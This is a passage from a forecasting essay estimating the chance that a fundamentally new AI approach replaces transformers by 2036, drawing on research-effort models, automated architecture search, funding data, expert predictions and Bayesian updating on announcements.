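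Nobody has measured this share, although it can change the estimate by more than a factor of twenty. The calculation also treats all the work before 2012 as a failed search for something new. Much of that work refined a few known methods, and counting less of it would raise the estimated chance.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The problems may also be getting harder as the number of researchers grows. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across many industries and firms, and found effort rising and results per researcher falling nearly everywhere. Chipmakers now need more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of a chip as they did in the early 1970s. The economists calculated that research effort must double every 13 years just to keep growth constant, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we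 might be running out of ideas* (2017).

The effort formula already allows for some of this. A thousand extra researcher-years is a smaller percentage of the total now than it was in 1970, so it adds less to the chance. Davidson justified counting in percentages with a standard model from economics,

d*A*/d*t* = δ*LA*^φ,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If φ is above zero, earlier progress makes researchers more productive, and if it is below zero, the remaining ideas are harder. He assumed that φ is less than 1, because the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate. He also assumed that each 1% improvement in technology has the same chance of producing the discovery. It follows that each 1% increase in total research has the same chance too.

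Counting progress instead of effort requires knowing how much progress the effort produces. Economists call this the return to research, *r*. When technology and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles every *D* years, the ten-year chance is then 1 − 2^(−10*r*/*D*). *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates *r* at 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish, which has the best data of the five kinds of software the paper covers. With effort doubling every five years, that value lowers the ten-year chance from 75% to 68%.

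The other estimates are much less precise. For linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints, the 90% interval for *r* runs from 0.245 to 3.095, which gives a chance from 29% to 99%. For the amount of experience reinforcement learning needs, the interval runs from 0.459 to 3.673. *Estimating Idea Production* also warns that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably overstates the return for chess by a lot. All of these figures describe the steady improvement of programs with a known goal. Nobody has data on the return on looking for a new kind of program, which could be far lower.

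### Who is looking, and with what money

Several well-funded companies now say they want to replace today's approach. Transformer reports how much they have recently raised. The last column below shows how the three statements for 2036 apply to what each company is building.

| Company | Money raised | Change if its approach took the lead |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | Over $1 billion | Architecture-level |
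| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | $1 billion | Possibly none |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Over $1 billion | Learning-level |
| Odyssey | $310 million | Possibly none |
| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | $13.5 million | Foundation-level, if symbols did most of the reasoning |

The listed start-ups have together raised at least $3.3 billion, of which about 0.4% went to the only one that might bring a foundation-level change. World Labs and Odyssey build world models, which predict how a scene will change, but theirs mainly generate what a viewer would see, and such a model could be a transformer trained on recordings. The list is incomplete, because at least one other start-up won't say what it is working on.

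Money raised is a poor guide to how soon any of them could lead. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, compared today's world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Improving them as much as GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 will take far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks. So little of this video exists that companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. AMI Labs has no plans for revenue, which gives its researchers time but suggests its investors don't expect a product soon.

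The largest laboratories are also looking. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build very large models that simulate the world, and Meta later hired away the leader of that work. Nobody outside these companies knows how many people or how much computing they assign to such projects. Their budgets are so large that even a small share could exceed everything the start-ups spend. Most of the money they put into these projects probably goes to architectures.

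### The hardware lottery

A good idea can fail because the machines of its time don't suit it. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers first worked out backpropagation in 1963 and had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s. But ordinary processors carry out instructions largely one after another and fetch data through a single channel to memory. Training a network with many layers means multiplying enormous tables of numbers, which overwhelmed that channel.

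The solution was the graphics processor (GPU), a chip developed for video games that does many simple calculations at once. Researchers began using GPUs to train networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

Software also favoured hand-written rules over neural networks. Until the mid-1990s, most students of AI learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules and make neural networks awkward to write. Hooker thinks hand-written rules stayed popular for so long in good part because they suited the tools.

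She expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised. By her figures, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays for itself only if people use it for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore design for the models people already run. Capsule networks, a design from 2017 that was meant to recognise objects from any angle, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to current systems and warns that chips designed for transformers could lead researchers to neglect diffusion models for text.

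Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how any idea would have done on different hardware. If she is broadly right, a forecaster has to make two opposing adjustments. Past failures become weaker evidence against an approach, since unsuitable chips may have caused them. But an approach that needs its own chip will take several years longer to reach the lead, which is a large delay in a ten-year window. Cost is less of an obstacle than it was, since a company that has raised $1 billion could pay for several chips at her 2020 prices, but money does much less to shorten development time.

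### Whether laboratories will wait

Commercial incentives also narrow the search. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better, because they don't need one. If progress stopped, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, then resume scaling from where it had stopped once one of them worked.

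If he is right, the chance of a change depends on whether transformers stall. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that they stall early enough to matter, a 50% chance of a change by the end of 2036 if they do, and a 5% chance if they don't. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5%, or 18.5%. Someone who accepts the argument should revise the forecast sharply upwards at the first good evidence of a stall.

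The argument is probably too strong about what happens before a stall. Recurrent networks were still improving when the transformer displaced them, and OpenAI hired Shazeer while scaling was still working. Alexander could fairly answer that paying for research is different from risking the next flagship model on it. He also expects a quick recovery, which requires that a suitable proposal already exist. That is a reasonable assumption for architectures, since many have been proposed. But if nobody has described the approach yet, a stall would lead more people to look for it without making it available within months.

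### Automated search

AI systems have begun to search for architectures themselves. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system of language models that designs and tests networks using linear attention, a family of designs that compress earlier text into a state of fixed size. One model picks a promising earlier design, reads summaries of past experiments and relevant papers, and writes the code for a variation. Other models check that the idea is new, train the network, fix errors and record what the experiment showed for use in the next round.

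ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on very small networks, with 20 million weights each. In 1,350 of them, the new design beat DeltaNet, the human design it started from. The team tested about 150 of these designs at 340 million weights and counted 105 as better than the existing ones. It then trained the best five at 1.3 billion weights. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The count of 105 depends heavily on how many designs the team had the compute to test, so it is weak evidence of how many good ones exist.

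The gains were small. Averaged over fourteen tests, the best new design scored 52.01%, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a leading human design. It beat DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did, but still by less than one percentage point. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search and only 0.29 on tests that had not. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used more memory, so some of the advantage would disappear if every design had the same computing time.

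Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where the ideas came from. It attributed about 52% to published research, 38% to the system's own experiments and 10% to original thinking. Among the 105 best designs, the share from original thinking was 6.6%. Those designs mostly combined familiar parts, such as gates that control how much information passes through.

ASI-Arch therefore searches within a known family. When the team applied its design rules to three related families, scores rose by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points, which suggests that the rules are useful beyond DeltaNet. But all of these designs are neural networks that learn by gradient descent to predict text. If one of them became the leading design, that would be an architecture-level change, and more experiments of this kind could not produce a deeper one.

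*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends automated search to training data and training algorithms. For architectures, it reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 successes, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as a second result. The search for training algorithms is closer to a learning-level change, though a new algorithm would count as one only if it replaced gradient descent or removed the need for human-made data.

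Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, tried to make the search less narrow. They worried that AI researchers reason in similar ways and so get stuck in the same part of the field. They gave sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering, and let each keep private notes. The team could afford only 80 rounds, so after everyone had one turn, the next went to the researcher with the highest value of

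*r̄ᵢ* + *c*√(log *N*/*Nᵢ*).

Here *r̄ᵢ* is the researcher's average reward, *Nᵢ* is the number of turns the researcher has had, *N* is the total for the team, and recent turns count for more. The second term favors researchers who have had few turns, and *c* sets how strongly.

The team's best design added a second, simpler memory to a network called Gated DeltaNet-2. With 1.3 billion weights and the same amount of training computation, it beat the original in every category of test. When Liu and colleagues removed the different backgrounds, the search stopped improving early. This supports their worry, and it means ten thousand copies of one model are not equivalent to ten thousand independent researchers. A forecaster who counts AI systems as effort should count each extra copy for less.

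Even this team could change only the part of the network that stores and retrieves information. The rules of both projects also favour ideas close to the starting point. A researcher on Liu's team earned a reward only for beating the best design so far, much like the objective rule in the maze experiment. ASI-Arch stopped any training run more than twice as slow as the original, and Liu and colleagues rejected designs that took at least 1.2 times as long per step. These speed limits are a sensible way to save money, but they make the search subject to the hardware lottery, because a design suited to another kind of chip would fail them.

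### How much research AI already does

Automated search could still matter a great deal if it led to much more research overall. The only broad measurements come from the companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to study. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

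Both figures are self-reported, and both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead. Even if Claude does lead 26% of the work, and all of it is added to what people did before, the total would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as large, which is less than half of one doubling. The rise from almost nothing in six months matters more, because it could shorten *D* considerably if it continued.

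It would shorten *D* mainly for questions that someone has already posed well. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that a large enough language model might invent a solution to continual learning, since it would be a researcher itself. He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks going outside the current paradigm will be too hard for such models. Others are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two. The searches described above fit his view so far, but nobody tested in them whether the models could leave the family they started in, because the designers told the systems to stay within it.

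### From an idea to the lead

A discovery in 2035 would probably come too late to become the leading approach by the end of 2036. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer was published, and people disagree about how far a new idea could get in a similar time. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, put the chance of general AI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Bouchard expects a better paradigm than language models eventually, but thinks that even if someone found it soon, going from conception to a working general AI in seven years would be extremely unlikely.

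Steven Byrnes replied that an accurate forecast of what language models would do by 2025 would have seemed absurd in 2018. At that time, they were the subject of only a paper or two, and the best systems could not pass a school science test for thirteen-year-olds. Seven years later, researchers had written some 40,000 papers about language models, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, and the models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes added that a new idea would now develop faster, because researchers have far more computing power, better software and more experience of running large systems.

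A commenter called titotal objected that engineers built those tools for the current approach, so a different one would run into obstacles of its own. Expecting otherwise, titotal argued, would be like assuming in 2020 that the work put into Google's search engine would make large language models easy to build. Byrnes accepted that only some of the tools would carry over, but pointed out that software written for the "big data" boom of the early 2010s later helped people train neural networks.

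Bouchard also questioned the example of language models. If they do lead to general AI, they had already taken seven years without reaching it, and most people who expected them to succeed allowed another two to seven, for a total of nine to fourteen. If they don't, their progress doesn't show that any approach can reach it in seven years. This is a fair objection to using one case as proof, but Byrnes needed only to show that seven years is not absurdly short, and the case does show that. He said he would have had little objection to a figure under 20%. The mathematical results of 2026 have also weakened part of Bouchard's original case, the claim that language models had never produced a new scientific discovery or theoretical insight.

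Much of the disagreement is about when to start counting. Byrnes's seven years cover only the time after an idea has become impressive enough for people to notice. He agrees that the path from the first obscure paper usually takes much longer. Counted from their first paper, neural networks took more than four decades.

The forecast for 2036 requires only that a new approach take the lead, not that it achieve general AI. But transformers will keep improving while the new approach catches up. Catching up also takes time, which leaves less time to find an idea that nobody has had yet. If the idea needs five years to take the lead, *t* in the effort formula is five instead of ten.

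| Years from idea to lead | Effort doubles every 10 years | Every 5 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 43% | 67% | 84% |
| 5 | 29% | 50% | 69% |
| 7 | 19% | 34% | 50% |

These figures still assume that the share of effort spent looking outside the current approach stays constant. If effort doubles every five years and that share has fallen as in the 1% example, a five-year delay reduces the chance from 18% to 7%. In Davidson's version, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, a five-year delay reduces the chance of a machine unlike anything yet described from 5.2% to 2.7%.

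## Updating on new results and expert opinion

In the ten years after making an estimate at the end of 2026, a forecaster will read many announcements of a successor to the transformer and hear many well-known researchers say that the field does or doesn't need one. Most of this news should hardly change the estimate, but a few kinds of result should change it a lot.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

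Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30% is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If *H* is the hypothesis and *E* is the new evidence, then

P(*H* | *E*)/P(not *H* | *E*) = P(*H*)/P(not *H*) × P(*E* | *H*)/P(*E* | not *H*).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 2 raises a 30% probability to 46%, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. People often judge an announcement by how well it fits a coming change and forget to ask how likely the same announcement would be if no change were coming.

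### A worked case: Pathway's announcement

In August 2026 Pathway published BDH-CQ, a small model that reasons without putting the steps into words. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported that the model cost up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model, and that scientists saw the start of a "post-transformer" era. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of an architecture-level change by the end of 2036 at an illustrative 30%. How much should the announcement have raised that estimate?

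That depends on how often companies and researchers make such claims, and nobody keeps a count. They made at least four in the fourteen months to August 2026. One was about Pathway's earlier model, which *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) claims performs at the level of a transformer. A guess of five a year across the whole field is probably too low.

Outsiders have tested two of the four closely. In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a brain-inspired network with 27 million weights, and claimed 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that the model scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which is still impressive for its size. But when the testers replaced the new architecture with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the transformer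 came within about five points without any tuning. Much of the performance came from a step the original paper had hardly discussed, in which the model feeds its answer back in and refines it. Going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

The Tiny Recursive Model, which followed later in 2025, had similar problems. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting over 1,000 attempts added 10.75 points to the model's score, and that most of its accuracy came at the first step, although it was supposed to work by repetition. The model solved no puzzles without their correct identifying labels.

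BDH-CQ avoids that last weakness. Engdahl and colleagues kept the test puzzles' examples and labels out of training, and on a related set of 160 puzzles the model solved 95 with meaningful labels and 96 with meaningless ones. Their evidence about scale is much weaker. They report "Transformer-like" scaling in early experiments with 1 billion to 600 billion weights but give no data, and elsewhere in the paper they say that whether the scaling carries over to this kind of reasoning is still untested in larger models. Two co-authors from outside the company, without access to the weights, carried out the audit that the paper calls independent. Even if the scaling claim is true, a design that only matches transformers has no obvious way to overtake them.

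The table turns this into a calculation. Each row starts from the result of the row above, except that the last two are alternatives.

| Evidence | Chance if a change is coming | Chance if not | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 30% |
| Someone announces a new architecture this year | 99.8% | 99.3% | 30.1% |
| The announcement is as good as Pathway's | 55% | 50% | 32% |
| An outside laboratory finds that it beats transformers at large scale | 10% | 2% | 70% |
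| An outside laboratory finds that it doesn't | 90% | 98% | 30% |

The percentages in the second row assume that announcements arrive at random, on average six a year if a change is coming and five a year if not. The chance of at least one in a year is then 1 − e^−6 or 1 − e^−5, which are almost the same, so learning that there was an announcement should barely change the forecast. The 55% and 50% reflect a judgment that this announcement is slightly better than usual.

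The 10% and 2% matter most. Five claims a year would make about fifty by the end of 2036, so we would expect about five successful tests in a future with a change and one in a future without. That seems reasonable, because a design can pass a fair test and still not take the lead. Olmo Hybrid passed one in pretraining, and no hybrid is publicly known to lead. If such cases are common enough to raise the 2% to 5%, a successful test raises the estimate to 49% instead of 70%.

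The forecaster's estimates after a success and after a failure, weighted by the chance of each result, must also average to the estimate held before the test. By these figures the test has about a 4.6% chance of success, so the estimates of 70% after a success and 30% after a failure average to the original 32%. A forecaster who is sure that the next test will raise the estimate should have raised it already. No outsider can run this test until Pathway publishes its update rules.

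The announcement should not affect the estimates for the deeper levels, since BDH-CQ would be only an architecture-level change. The forecaster also should not update again after reading the Live Science article, since it reports on the same paper.

### Results that would change the estimate most

At the architecture level, how quickly a rival improves with scale matters more than its score in a small test. Suppose a transformer's error falls as *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the computing used in training as a multiple of the amount in a small test. A rival starts with 10% more error, but its error falls as 1.1 × *C*^−*b*, with *b* larger than 0.05. The two are equal when

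*C* = 1.1^(1/(*b* − 0.05)).

The rival needs about 117 times more computing to catch up if *b* is 0.07, about 14,000 times more if *b* is 0.06, and about 190 million times more if *b* is 0.055. Small differences in the slope therefore determine whether a rival could lead by 2036 or would never lead, and researchers can't measure them reliably from two or three small models. They need results over a wide range of sizes, preferably from someone who did not invent the design.

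The likelihood ratios below are rough judgments, and readers can substitute their own.

| Observation | Level | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's error falls clearly faster than a transformer's over a thousandfold range of computing | Architecture | 5 |
| A leading developer chooses a rival design for its next flagship model | Architecture | 20 |
| Someone trains a large network without gradient descent and matches one trained with it | Learning | 10 |
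| A system that uses no human data does well at open-ended work outside games | Learning | 10 |
| Current systems still can't learn lastingly from experience after a hundredfold increase in computing | Learning | 1.5 |
| A transformer learns language from as few words as a child hears | Learning | 0.5 |
| A system without a neural network beats neural networks on a general test | Foundation | 20 |

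A persistent failure of current systems has a low ratio because it is evidence that the field needs something new, not that anyone is about to find it. Even then, it counts only if it persists while developers try hard to fix it. People also tend to change the test when a system passes it. To prevent this, Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, suggests that anyone who believes language models have a fundamental limit should name now a line the models will never cross, and agree to admit a mistake if they cross it. One of his examples was that models can't generate new knowledge, which he thought might be the last such barrier. The mathematical results of 2026 have made that claim very hard to defend.

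At the foundation level, even strong evidence leaves plenty of doubt, since a likelihood ratio of 20 raises an estimate of 1% only to 17%. The absence of a discovery provides almost no evidence. In Davidson's model with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of a machine unlike anything yet described within ten years is 2.6%. After five more years without one, the chance for the following ten would still be 2.6%. The chance of one by the end of 2036 would by then have dropped to 1.3%, but only because half the time had passed.

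### If scaling stalls

A stall in transformer progress would raise the estimate, mostly at the architecture level, where laboratories already have proposals to try. It would also make transformers easier for a rival to catch. A rival that is 20 points behind on Epoch's index and gains 10 points a year would catch up in two years if transformers stopped improving, but would never catch up if they also gained 10 points a year.

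The increase would be smaller if investors withdrew their money. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares today's boom with the 1980s boom in expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules. By 1985, companies were investing about $1 billion a year in them. When customers found that the programs were brittle, expensive to maintain and unable to learn, research funding fell along with commercial investment. Researchers turned to other ideas, including machine learning and programs that adapted solutions from past cases, but neural networks became the leading approach only in 2012, more than twenty years after the bust began.

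Senator thinks a boom can end in success on the scale of the internet, in a gradual settling into realistic uses, or in disillusionment, as that one did. The present boom is far larger, with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in 2024. It has also narrowed research. At AAAI, a major AI conference, the number of papers with large language models in the title rose from 1 in 2022 to 264 in 2025. A bust would free many language model researchers to work on something else, but it would also take away the computers they need to test it at scale.

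Suppose that after a stall, funding has a 70% chance of continuing and a 30% chance of collapsing. If the chance of a change by the end of 2036 is 50% with continued funding and 15% after a collapse, the overall chance is about 40%. These figures are invented, and they fit a stall in 2028 much better than one in 2034, which would leave little time for anything to replace the transformer.

A forecaster should also be slow to conclude that progress has stalled. In March 2025 Carlini thought GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, and he saw this as a possible sign that larger models were bringing smaller gains. Scores then kept rising, partly because of reinforcement learning, and the leading systems were still transformers as far as public evidence shows.

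### What prominent researchers expect

Many of the best-known opinions are about whether today's approach can reach human-level or general AI. Few include a date by which another approach will take over.

Before he left Meta in 2025, Yann LeCun said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", as quoted in Transformer. At Davos in January 2025, he also predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models of today's kind as the central part of an AI system. This prediction is more useful here because it gives a date. If such models are still central in January 2030, he will have been wrong about the timing, but he could still be right that scaling them is not enough to reach human-level AI.

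Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling" and that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. If the probability is spread evenly over that range, about 40% of it falls before the end of 2036. But such a system could still be a neural network trained by gradient descent on human data, in which case it might not count as a change at any level.

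Gary Marcus argued in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and should be combined with explicit symbols. Progress since then is strong evidence that the wall was not close, but weaker evidence against the combination, because developers now routinely connect language models to programs that calculate, search and check proofs. Marcus could reasonably claim some credit for that, though connecting models to such programs falls short of a foundation-level change.

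Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is closer to the middle. In a podcast interview that Transformer quoted in 2026, he said that existing techniques might scale up to general AI "with some innovation", and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. The chance of a new approach by 2036 should be lower. Suppose that any missing ideas have an even chance of being found and used in the leading systems by then, and a one-in-three chance of meeting any of the three statements. Combined with his 50%, that gives about 8%. If nothing is missing, a new approach might still win by being cheaper, and a 10% chance of that adds 5 points, for a total of 13%.

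Carlini, who studies the security of machine learning, argued for very wide error bars on forecasts of language models' progress. He would not have been surprised if the models could do most or all economically useful cognitive work better than experts within three to five years, or if they had improved only in ordinary ways after five. He still believed that something fundamental would get in the way of exponential growth, but had "no earthly idea" what. He disclosed that he was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this.

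On the other side, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that general AI by 2027 was strikingly plausible if existing trends continued. His trends included better algorithms as well as more computing, so he was not claiming that size alone would be enough. Bubeck and colleagues described "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 in 2023, and Senator attributes to them the view that scaling could be enough. Yet in their own summary they mention a possible need to move beyond predicting the next word. Fewer people expect no new approach at all than one would think from the public debate.

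The most-cited survey on the subject accompanied a report that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve general AI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in academia and 53% in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Only 19% worked for companies, so the survey is weak evidence of what the people who train the largest models think.

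The question covered current approaches in general, not only language models, but left out what would replace them and when. Someone who thinks general AI needs a new discovery would have answered "very unlikely" whether they expected that discovery next year or in two centuries.

Nearly all of these people have something to gain from being believed. LeCun's company raised its money on the premise that language models are not enough. Hassabis runs a laboratory that sells language models, and Aschenbrenner went on to start an investment fund built around his forecast. Academics mostly can't afford to train very large models, so they benefit if funders believe that the field needs new ideas more than bigger computers. In March 2026, Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of LeCun's company, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money. These interests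 make the opinions less informative, because the people who hold them would probably have expressed them anyway. They don't make the opinions wrong, and LeCun held his view for years before he had a company to fund.

### How well experts have predicted progress

Experts have forecast AI poorly, mostly by underestimating progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave it an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's 2026 paper, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, reports that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating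 progress.

Carlini, for example, studied language models professionally from about 2018 to 2021 and thought they were toys with no practical use, even after GPT-3 came out.

Experts mainly underestimated how far the existing approach would go, which isn't evidence that they also underestimate the chance of a new one. Correcting for that error should lower confidence in the 76%, and so lower the estimated need for a replacement. However, some of the surprise came from reasoning models, which were a new idea as well as a larger investment. Experts may therefore be slow to foresee new ideas in general, though this argument is weaker.

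### Testing AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might forecast better than people because they have read far more of the scientific literature. Two projects from 2026 tested this on research published after a cutoff date.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues turned 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, in eight disciplines, into 17,429 questions. They asked six models whether an advance would happen by a certain date, in which month it would appear, which of several methods would achieve it, and how they would solve the problem themselves.

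The models were good at picking the method from a list. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to propose a method without a list, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists had done. The models could not tell whether an advance would happen. Their accuracy on those questions ranged from 45% to 53%, below the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no".

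All six models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from 4 to 26 months. Part of that error probably comes from the test's design, which includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Because the test leaves out advances that are taking longer than expected, even a well-calibrated forecaster would look too pessimistic on average.

People did better than GPT-4o in a smaller comparison covering 100 events in AI. Given the same background material, they correctly judged whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, against 52.5% for the model. But GPT-4o was already an old model, and the volunteers answered after many of the events had taken place. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, though some answers may still have drawn on half-remembered results.

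*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025 to set seven tasks, such as predicting who would work together, how many citations a paper would get and which topics would grow. In the most relevant task, a model received the earlier papers that had most influenced a new one and wrote a title and abstract for the new paper. Another model then scored the result from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real abstract.

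The best system, a version of GPT-5 that could search the earlier literature, scored 5.86. Submitting the abstract of one of the influential papers, chosen at random, scored 4.31. The system did about 1.5 points better than repeating old work, even though the test included information about which old work mattered. Knowing which ideas to combine is a large part of making a discovery, and nobody can identify those ideas in advance for an approach that doesn't exist yet.

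Trends in the popularity of topics were also hard to predict. The best simple method that Ajith and colleagues tried explained only 17% of the variation across 202 topics, compared with 15% for a straight line. They also had models write a simulated year of AI papers, each building on the last. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones from that year and became increasingly similar. This is another reason to give less weight to each extra AI researcher.

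Neither project tested forecasts of a new approach, and Wu and colleagues say that predicting scientific paradigms remains an open question. The results still suggest that a forecaster can ask current models which of several described rival approaches has the most plausible mechanism, but shouldn't rely on them to estimate the chance that any of those approaches will succeed.

### Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no fire alarm

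Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there will be no sign everyone recognises that such a system is close. He began with an experiment from 1968 in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In his view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it shows people that everyone else knows there is a fire, so they can leave without looking foolish.

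In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that general AI would have no equivalent of a fire alarm, a shared signal that it is time to act. Experts can fail to foresee a breakthrough even when they are about to make it themselves, as Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi did. To an outsider, research two years before a breakthrough may look much like research twenty years before. And people who promise to take the possibility seriously once they see a clear sign rarely say what that sign would be, so each new result can seem unimpressive after the fact.

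Yudkowsky was writing about general AI, but most of his argument also applies to the discovery of a fundamentally different approach. There would be no agreed warning whether the discovery was two years away or fifty, so the absence of one has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence that the discovery is either near or far off.

The argument is less convincing if it means that no useful warnings exist. In *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021), Katja Grace replied that people often act on evidence that builds up gradually, without a single decisive signal. A forecaster can change an estimate before everyone else agrees. Fields can also reach agreement quickly when a test is easy to run and decisive, as physicists did within months of the discovery of the first high-temperature superconductors.

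How much warning to expect therefore depends on how different the new approach is. A new architecture should give some warning before it overtakes existing ones, at least if its inventors publish their comparisons. For a new way of learning, the amount of warning depends on whether Ryan or Byrnes is right about weaker early versions. For a machine unlike anything yet described, Yudkowsky's argument holds almost completely, because nobody could say in advance which odd result was the warning.
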